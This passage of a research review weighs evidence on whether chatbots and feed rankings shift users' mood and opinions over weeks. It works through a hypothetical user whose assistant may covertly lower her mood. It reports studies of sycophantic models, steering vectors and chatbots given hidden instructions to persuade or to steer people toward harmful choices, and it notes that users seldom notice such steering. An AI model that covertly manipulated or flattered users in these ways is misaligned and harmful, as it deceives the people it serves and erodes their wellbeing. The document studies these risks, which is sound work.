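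About three-quarters of the participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X, and the share was nearly the same in the treatment and control groups. So a change to people's feeds can make them measurably angrier without their noticing the change.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much longer test, which altered volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Some of the 9,386 participants kept the normal feed, and the others received one of five new rankings. One ranking moved compassionate and reasoned posts up, another did this and also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added news from credible outlets. By the last survey, in January 2025, participants had used their new feeds for roughly three to four months, about as long as Ana's case lasted.

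The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with five questions about how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their lives. The rankings also had no significant effect on answers to a weekly question in the feed about whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted, though few people answered it. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, on an index that included whether anything there had affected them negatively.

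This is the best evidence so far that a feed can be changed for months without causing a growing shift in mood. However, only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and the extension did not change the feeds on their phones. The rankings were also designed to reduce political hostility, so a ranking designed to change mood might do more. Stanford (2025) reported that the team behind the X experiment was looking into interventions to improve mental health.

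### The size to expect

| Study | Change to the feed | Length | Outcome | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Emotional posts hidden | 1 week | Emotion words in users' posts | 0.008 to 0.02 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook removed | 5 extra weeks | Feelings over four weeks | 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Instagram removed | 5 extra weeks | Feelings over four weeks | 0.04, uncertain |
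| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | Anger and sadness while reading | About 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 3 to 4 months | Well-being over two weeks | None detected |

An investigator should expect a changed feed to shift the average user's general mood over weeks by between 0 and 0.06 SD. About 0.1 SD is plausible for a sensitive group or a drastic change. A claim of 0.3 SD may be true, but it more likely reflects a momentary reaction or a very small sample. Comparing heavy users with light ones can't replace an experiment. When Allcott and colleagues tried such comparisons on their own data, the estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

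A conversation could have a larger effect than a feed. Most of what Ana sees in a feed is not about her, and the other posts weaken the effect of any slanted ones. In the X study, participants who received extra hostile posts got about 11 a day, while participants overall saw an average of 158 posts a day. Ana's assistant can slant every reply, and its replies are about her own manager, knee and money. It also remembers what troubled her last month. The Google DeepMind experiments also suggest a larger effect, since conversation often changed beliefs more than static text did.

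Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Posts in a feed often carry real news about people Ana cares about, and a friend's illness would sadden her even if the friend described it neutrally. The assistant can only change how she sees events she already knows about. She can answer back, ask for a more hopeful reading or close the app after ten minutes, whereas the participants on X spent an average of 44 minutes a day with their feeds open. She also may not take gloomy remarks from a machine as seriously as those from a friend.

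## How much weeks of talking to a chatbot shift mood

The feed experiments left open whether a conversation would move mood more than a feed does. Several teams have paid people to talk to chatbots for weeks and asked them how they felt. The chatbot's manner measurably affects mood right after a conversation, but over a month it has almost no effect on people's general mood. It does change how attached they feel to the chatbot and perhaps how satisfied they are with other people. These trials used chatbots that were warmer, colder, more flattering or more helpful than usual, but none that had secretly been made gloomy, so they offer only indirect evidence on Ana's case.

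### One conversation

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked 334 people in the US to have three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, on randomly chosen topics such as gratitude, guilt or a time they had felt depressed. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics for a minute each and got no reply. After every conversation or journal entry, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

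The people who chatted were happier on nine of the twelve topics, with the biggest differences on the unhappy ones. The reported t of 5.32 for the overall difference implies a d of about 0.5, far larger than any effect in the feed experiments. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the people who chatted were on average almost eight years older and less likely to be women (43% against 62%). The difference remained after adjustment for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. The two groups' opening messages, written before the chatbot replied, were also similar in length and tone.

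Heffner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's but stayed more positive. In their regression, a user averaging 3 got replies averaging about 5.7, and a user averaging 8 got replies averaging about 8.6. On unhappy topics, users' messages became more positive as the conversation went on, and the tone of the chatbot's last message predicted the tone of the user's next message better than the user's own last message did.

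The user and the chatbot influenced each other equally strongly, which again raises the worry about feedback loops. In these data, though, the effect faded with each exchange. Based on the published coefficients, if both sides were one point more cheerful than expected, the next pair of messages would be about 0.55 points more cheerful and the pair after that 0.3.

Heffner and colleagues explain the happiness ratings with what they call sentiment prediction errors. The idea comes from experiments on rewards, in which people's happiness from minute to minute depends less on what they get than on whether it beats what they expected. Here the tone of a person's own message stands in for the reward. The expected tone of the opening message is neutral, a 5, and the expected tone of every later message is that of the opening one. With the weights that fitted the data best, the model is

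happiness = baseline + 2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)

where "first", "middle" and "last" are the tones of the user's first message, the average of the middle ones, and the last. Suppose Ana opens with a message about her manager that rates 3. If her tone stays at 3, the model puts her 4.4 points below the baseline. If her middle messages average 5 and her last one is a 6, she ends only 0.4 points below it.

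The formula fits the ratings well but is weaker evidence of the chatbot's effect. The researchers assumed the expectations rather than measuring them. Someone who cheers up for any reason will probably write more cheerfully too, so the last two terms would carry positive weights even if the replies had no effect. An answer to "describe a situation where you felt very low" also starts near the bottom of the scale, so the tone of later messages can rise much further than it can fall. On happy topics, users' tone drifted down. The journal writers sent only one message per topic, so it is unknown how their tone would have changed without a chatbot.

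### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

In the most informative trial, which lasted four weeks, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how relationship-seeking a model was (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). A relationship-seeking model acts as a companion by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user.

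They controlled this trait with a steering vector. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a list added to these at one layer. The researchers trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adding or subtracting half or all of the vector, or leaving it out. In simulated tests, the steered model kept its assigned manner even when a user asked it to talk differently, but a model given written instructions often did not.

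The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census by age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. Each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either their own wellbeing or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made no detectable difference to mood or health.

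The half who discussed their wellbeing rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. After adjusting for mood beforehand, people with a relationship-seeking model scored 2.53 points higher in valence on a 100-point scale than people with a relationship-avoiding one (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69). With Ana's SD of 15, this would be 0.17 SD. The width of the interval suggests that people's adjusted averages over the month had an SD of only about 8, which would make the effect 0.3 SD.

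The relationship-seeking groups' advantage shrank over the weeks. Their ratings after a conversation fell by 0.12 points a session, while those in the relationship-avoiding groups fell by 0.04, a change small enough to be chance. If both changes were steady, the gap closed by about 0.08 points a session, from 3.3 points on the first day to 1.8 on the twentieth. People evidently get used to a chatbot's manner (habituation), and an investigator should expect the same with any change of tone. A company that measured the effect in the first week and multiplied it by the number of weeks would overestimate it.

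Kirk and colleagues also gave people standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 SD on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD on social health, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

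The same people whose mood was measurably better after each conversation were no better off at the end of the month. The earlier estimates of carry-over make this unsurprising. If a conversation lifts mood by 0.17 SD and about a fifth of that lasts until morning, the remaining effect is about 0.03 SD. An effect that small fits inside the interval, though the comparison is rough because the two figures use different SDs.

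The topic mattered slightly more than the manner. After a month of discussing personal matters, people's emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than that of people who had discussed policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether personal conversations did harm or just lacked a benefit that policy conversations had, Kirk and colleagues turned to a second trial, in which 1,506 people from the same pool had one session with the model and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. Compared with this single-session group, people who had discussed policy for a month were 0.09 SD better off and those who had discussed their feelings were no different, which suggests a missed benefit. But assignment to the two trials was not random, and the printed interval for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Also, no group discussed their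 feelings every day with a person or in a diary, so dwelling on one's troubles each weekday might slightly lower emotional health even without a chatbot.

### Wanting more and liking less

Besides mood, the trial tracked how engaging and helpful people found the models. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage.

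Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. People who had used relationship-seeking models also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on.

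Kirk and colleagues compare this to the split between "wanting" and "liking" in addiction research, where people pursue something more as they enjoy it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing the pattern, but some of these will be there by chance, because the classification depends on whether two noisy trends rise or fall. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

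Most of the effects peaked when the researchers applied half of the steering vector and were weaker when they applied all of it, so more companionship did not always mean more attachment. The researchers also scored 100 models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, not far below the peak.

Attachment is a better candidate than mood for an effect that builds up over time. It also makes causes harder to identify, because users who grow attached will talk to the system more and so receive more of whatever else it does. The steering vector also changed several things at once. On a test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at the most distant setting the researchers tried to 89% at the most companionable, so flattery may account for part of the apparent effect of warmth.

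### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, isolated flattery more carefully. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The versions had the same instructions on style and tone but differed in how they treated the user's views. For the neutral version, a second pass removed any validating language from the reply. Over three weeks, the chatbot users had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse someone help, chosen because uncritical support could do damage. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

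People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the other two. Over the three weeks, their mood and most of their other ratings after each session stayed flat or fell slightly. Only their feeling that the AI understood them grew. The sycophantic version did no better or worse than the other two on broader emotional wellbeing.

Yet the people the AI flattered were less satisfied with their real social lives, though they spent just as much time with other people. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because the AI compared more favourably with other people. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for 41%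 of the difference in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 1,099 people did not support another explanation, that flattered users came away blaming their friends, but it involved only a single conversation.

This result comes closer than any other in the chatbot literature to the flattering version of Ana's assistant, where each conversation is pleasant and her mood looks normal, but something outside the conversations gets slightly worse. The result needs replicating. Satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure. The study compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so the neutral one might have raised satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one lowering it. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effect grows, levels off or fades.

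### Heavy use and loneliness

People often misquote the results of a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, because it contains a randomised comparison and a correlation that point to different conclusions. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

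The randomised conditions had no significant effect on any of these. People who chose to talk for longer, whatever their condition, ended up lonelier and more dependent and saw less of other people. This second finding is a correlation, even though the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other.

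*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), the first version of the same paper, reported small benefits of voice over text. That analysis held daily usage constant, but the conditions had changed usage. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for about six minutes a day, and people with text for a little over four. Adjusting for something the treatment alters undoes part of the randomisation, so the revised summary is the one to cite. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a slight fall in loneliness across all participants may only reflect the season.

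Trials that include a comparison group find modest benefits from chatbots at best. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness over a week. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a two-week trial with university students. Loneliness fell most among students who messaged another student chosen at random, while a supportive chatbot did no better than keeping a journal. Negative mood fell in both the chatbot group and the group with a human partner, according to a summary by Lila Metko. The human partners had the advantage of meeting in person at the start.

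Two observational studies followed people for about a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times, at four-month intervals. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for company by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the survey after that. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not predict feeling less connected.

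The study's main strength is that it surveyed the same people repeatedly, which helps to establish which change came first. This design cannot exclude a third cause, such as a slowly developing depression that produces both chatbot use and loneliness. Chatbots showed an effect on a single-question measure but not on the more stable scale. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn suggests that a stable trait is harder to shift. Another possible explanation is that one of two exploratory tests came out positive by chance. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, adds that only 979 people completed all four surveys and that fewer than a third used chatbots socially at any one time.

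*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. How intensely people used it at the first survey did not directly predict their later wellbeing. But intense users tended to remain intense users, and those who were still intense users at the second survey saw less of other people and reported lower wellbeing. The indirect links this creates between early use and later wellbeing are tiny, at −0.02 or −0.03 standard deviations. They also rest on later use, social contact and wellbeing that people reported in the same survey, so low wellbeing could just as well have come first and led people to use the app more and see others less.

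### Six months with an app that tries to help

Only one large randomised trial has followed people for longer than Ana's three months. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half of them free access to an app called Mindsurf. The other half got access after six months. Mindsurf combines a chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises, all based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what improves their mood.

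On an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing, the women with access scored 0.30 SD better after one and two months and 0.25 SD better after six. Severe depression became about a quarter less common. The researchers also sent a weekly message asking the women to pick a happy, neutral or sad face. In the first week, the share choosing the happy face was 10 percentage points higher in the group with the app. The gap grew to about 20 points by weeks four to six, then narrowed. The weekly figures are slightly less reliable than the survey results because more women in the app group stopped replying.

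In the first week, 82% of the women with access opened the app, but by the end of the six months fewer than 10% did. Women with access used it for an average of four hours in total. Those given six months of access benefited no more than those given three.

The simple model of daily mood cannot produce this result, since a direct lift would fade within days of the last conversation. Something slower must have changed. The surveys suggest the improvement lasted because the women slept about ten minutes longer a night, exercised more, felt less isolated and kept up the breathing exercises and routines the app had recommended. Sleep and habits statistically accounted for up to half of the improvement. This result is the best available evidence that talking to software can change a person's usual mood, not just their mood for an evening.

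Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found something similar on a smaller scale with Flourish, the wellbeing app mentioned earlier for its lack of manipulative tactics. For six weeks, 486 US students were either given the app or put on a waiting list. Those with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.23 SD in week four and 0.33 SD in week six. Negative feelings, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

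### From open help to covert harm

The Mexican trial shows that text on a phone can noticeably shift general mood over months. Economists and mental health experts seem to have doubted this, since a panel of them predicted an effect of about 0.13 SD before the results were out. The trial only partly supports the inference that, if an app can raise mood by 0.3 SD, an assistant with the opposite aim could lower it by as much.

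The rest of the inference is much weaker, because the app worked with the women's cooperation. They had answered an advertisement about emotional wellbeing, knew what the app was for, and did the exercises. Ana will not do exercises to feel worse, and she would notice if the assistant openly advised her to sleep less and stop exercising. Both apps were also compared with a waiting list, so their effects include whatever people gain from expecting to get better, whereas someone whose mood was being secretly lowered would not expect any change. Angelucci and colleagues checked that women were not simply reporting what the researchers hoped to hear, but a real improvement caused by expectation would pass that check.

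The women were distressed and had plenty of room to improve, so 0.3 SD is too high an estimate for contented users. It may also be easier to worsen the mood of people in distress, but no trial has tested this, and none could do so ethically.

The lasting gains came through sleep, habits and contact with others, and an assistant could do harm through the same route without giving openly bad advice, for example by agreeing each time Ana feels too tired to see a friend. The sycophancy trial found a small effect of roughly this kind. So 0.3 SD is best treated as a generous upper estimate of how much months of conversation might affect an average user, and a claim of covert harm on that scale should come with evidence that the person's routine or relationships also changed.

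The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the better guide to the effect of changing only a chatbot's manner. Its interval for emotional health, 0.05 SD either way, is about as narrow as the range from the feed experiments, so conversation has not so far been shown to affect general mood more than feeds do. The figure could be too low for present systems, because an average over the general population can hide a few people who react strongly, and because the researchers used an open model much smaller than the leading ones of its time.

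| Study | Comparison | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | Chatbot or journal, groups recruited separately | About 5 minutes | Happiness right afterwards | About +0.5 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | 4 weeks | Valence right after a conversation | +2.5 points of 100, shrinking |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | 4 weeks | Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
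| Kirk and colleagues | Personal or policy topics | 4 weeks | Emotional health | −0.06 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral model | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social life | −0.20 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; type of topic | 4 weeks | Loneliness and dependence | None detected |
| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing app or waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive feelings | +0.33 SD |
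| Angelucci and colleagues | Therapy app or later access | 6 months | Mental health index | +0.29 SD |
| Folk and Dunn | More or less social use, not randomised | 12 months | Emotional isolation | Higher after increased use |
| Zhang and colleagues | More or less intense use, not randomised | About 12 months | Wellbeing | −0.02 to −0.03 SD, indirect |

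## Does covert AI persuasion last, and do people notice it?

In an experiment published in November 2026, a chatbot had a secret aim to pursue for weeks, unlike the chatbots in those trials. The aim was to change people's opinion of a policy rather than their mood, but the experiment resembles Ana's case in other ways, since people already knew the assistant, its instruction was hidden, and it pushed gently for about two months. Opinions barely moved, but some of the reasons for that would not apply to mood.

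### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The 4,423 who enrolled could give it a summary of their preferences from an AI they already used. For the first four weeks they did assigned tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, and grew to trust it slightly more. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

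For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional payment to everyone, with people who supported it, and in favour of it with people who opposed it. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came, it was to leave the subject alone. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction, as did the remaining 632, who also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

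The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This effect is only just statistically significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for a shift in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD. For a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, support changed by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 with the open conversation. Weekly surveys detected no covert effect in any week and no sign that it grew.

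Dropout is unlikely to explain the result. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, and those who answered had similar backgrounds and earlier opinions in all three groups.

### Few openings, weak messages and fading

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it connects with many everyday subjects, but it came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention of UBI.

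A mention was also not always an argument, because the chatbot sometimes hedged. Among people who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is twice the average effect, but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. So the shortage of openings explains a factor of two of the difference, and something else must explain the remaining factor of about five.

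Timing probably explains part of the gap between the open and covert effects. People answered the survey questions straight after the open conversation, whereas a covert argument might be weeks old by then. Among the 24% of respondents who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, the covert instruction had an effect of 0.099 SD. Among those with an opening in the previous seven days, the effect was 0.059 SD. For the people an argument reached, the one-day effect rises to 0.14 SD. The effect of the open conversation is still about two and a half times as large, which may simply be because the chatbot said more about UBI. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 212 words in an open conversation and 54 in a covert one.

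On this reading, the influence was rare and weak, and it had often faded before anyone measured it. How much each of these factors contributed is uncertain. Velez and colleagues defined these time windows after the experiment, and they warn against treating the estimates as causal because people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from others. This concern is somewhat reduced because an opening counted whether or not the chatbot used it, and people with and without the covert instruction had about the same number of openings.

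They also found that people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion changed their opinions no more than people with few, even though they went on to have more persuasive conversations (1.87 on average, against 0.78). This is only weak evidence that extra exposure has no effect. If each persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 0.03 SD, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

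In July 2026, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot in which they paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so the subject was sure to come up. For some participants, they secretly instructed the chatbot to stress the benefits of social media for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The secret instruction moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the UBI instruction. So covert influence on opinion is feasible when the subject comes up, though the researchers had not preregistered this pilot.

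### How long a changed opinion lasts

The pilot's effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after about nine, which is indistinguishable from zero. The UBI effect was so small that the researchers cancelled the follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long it lasted. The other evidence on persistence comes from open persuasion, where the effects are large enough to track.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

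The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Models told to give facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, and this instruction also worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the person's values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Training models to persuade raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

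Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including championship debaters and professional canvassers, and found the AI more persuasive than every group. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters. This supports the idea that a passing remark is weakly persuasive, since one or two sentences cannot include many claims.

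Five to ten months later, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the people again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. In a separate test with real donations to charity, the AI's effect had disappeared after about four and a half months.

These results suggest that the effect of persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. About 14% of the effect remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left almost nothing. Perhaps a few people change their minds permanently while most gradually return to their earlier views. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and issues.

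The best-known example of a more durable change involves conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo gave believers evidence against the particular theory they held. Their belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern about the paper after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. According to Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, the analysis had not applied the stated screening rules consistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected files that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show the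 20% drop and its persistence. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 SD on average, so this paper is not the only evidence for the immediate effect.

The effects of debunking may last longer than those of other persuasion because people remember a specific fact, and most of what they later read agrees with it. People misled by an AI will more often come across evidence against their new belief. If this explanation is right, debunking is a poor guide to how long the effects of covert manipulation last.

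| Study | Subject | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after 3 weeks, 0.03 SD after about 9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political issues | About 9 to 12 points for recent leading models | 36% to 42% left after 1 month (GPT-4o) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
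| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | About 20% less belief | Still present after 2 months |

All of these figures except the pilot's were measured after a single conversation. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to a model about the same subject once a week for four weeks and rate how far each conversation had changed their views. The data can show whether those ratings rise or fall over the month, but not what the AI caused, because there was no comparison group that didn't talk to a model.

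### Whether people notice

The covert group in the UBI experiment did notice something, rating the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than ordinary users did on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. Openly persuasive conversations raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD. The covert group was also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it, but trusted it as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages.

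A difference of 0.13 SD is too small to tell you much about one person. If you picked one user from each group at random, the covertly influenced one would give the higher rating only about 54 times in 100. But for an investigator with data from thousands of users, these ratings were a better sign of the hidden instruction than the opinions it was meant to change, which moved by only 0.034 SD. The participants may have been unusually alert because they had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material.

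People noticed less in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the personal dilemmas, the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Some participants talked the problem over with a neutral assistant, and others with one whose hidden aim was to steer them towards a harmful option.

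In the personal dilemmas, 42% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial dilemmas, about 60% shifted with the manipulative assistant and a third with the neutral one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference to these rates, so its hidden aim was enough to raise them without the list.

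Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the personal dilemmas, 8% to 10% of the people who used them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 2.5% of those who used the neutral assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. In the financial dilemmas, 13% to 29% of those who used the manipulative assistants mentioned such signs. The researchers had not asked about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. The choices were also imaginary, and people might take more care over a real quarrel with a friend.

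People can fail to notice an AI's influence even when it appears as text on their screen. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions for finishing their sentences favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, but most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

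A more specific warning did help in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, where 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. The warnings began after the third reply, with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and users could open them to see the phrase, the tactic and the likely motive. People's belief moved towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without warnings, but by only 3.3 points with them. People who were warned also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (d = 0.84). The warning given to the writing-assistant users may have failed because it was only a general caution.

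However, the interface took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not reveal. When the researchers asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with human judges'. Even people who saw the warnings confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 1 in 20 of their messages, and far more often argued with what it had said.

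False claims don't reliably make people suspect a persuader of lying either. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

In a well-known case outside the laboratory, researchers linked to the University of Zurich spent months posting AI-written comments, without disclosing it, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The forum's members learned about it because the researchers told the moderators in 2025. Unlike Ana, who could compare her assistant with how it used to sound, they were reading comments from strangers.

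### From opinions to moods

Eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed opinions, but eight weeks of covert gloom could still change moods, because an assistant can be gloomy whatever the subject. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and only about 1.2 of them contained an argument for the assigned side, whereas a gloomy tone could affect all 65. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a related possibility, in which a provider makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in politically sensitive conversations. It notes that outsiders have little insight into how providers choose such settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are.

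However, a low mood usually lifts by itself, whereas an opinion tends to stay changed until someone argues the other side or the person forgets why they changed it, and friends seldom bring up a topic like basic income. If about 40% of a change in opinion remains after a month, and it fades at a steady rate, about 0.97 of it carries over from each day to the next. The diary studies found a daily carry-over of between 0.10 and 0.44 for mood. In the simple model used earlier, a daily push of 0.02 SD for 90 days would move an opinion by about 0.6 SD, but would move a mood with a carry-over of 0.3 by only 0.03 SD. The estimate for opinions assumes that every push works as well as the first, which is doubtful when the assistant keeps repeating one argument. The UBI experiment could not test this assumption, since most people heard one argument or none.

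The research on persuasion also provides little evidence about tone. The models changed opinions by giving people many facts, and a gloomy description of Ana's day contains few. Facts would matter if the assistant influenced her by instilling a lasting belief, such as that her colleagues dislike her. But unlike someone with a new opinion about basic income, she would see evidence against her belief whenever a colleague was friendly, unless she had begun to avoid her colleagues.

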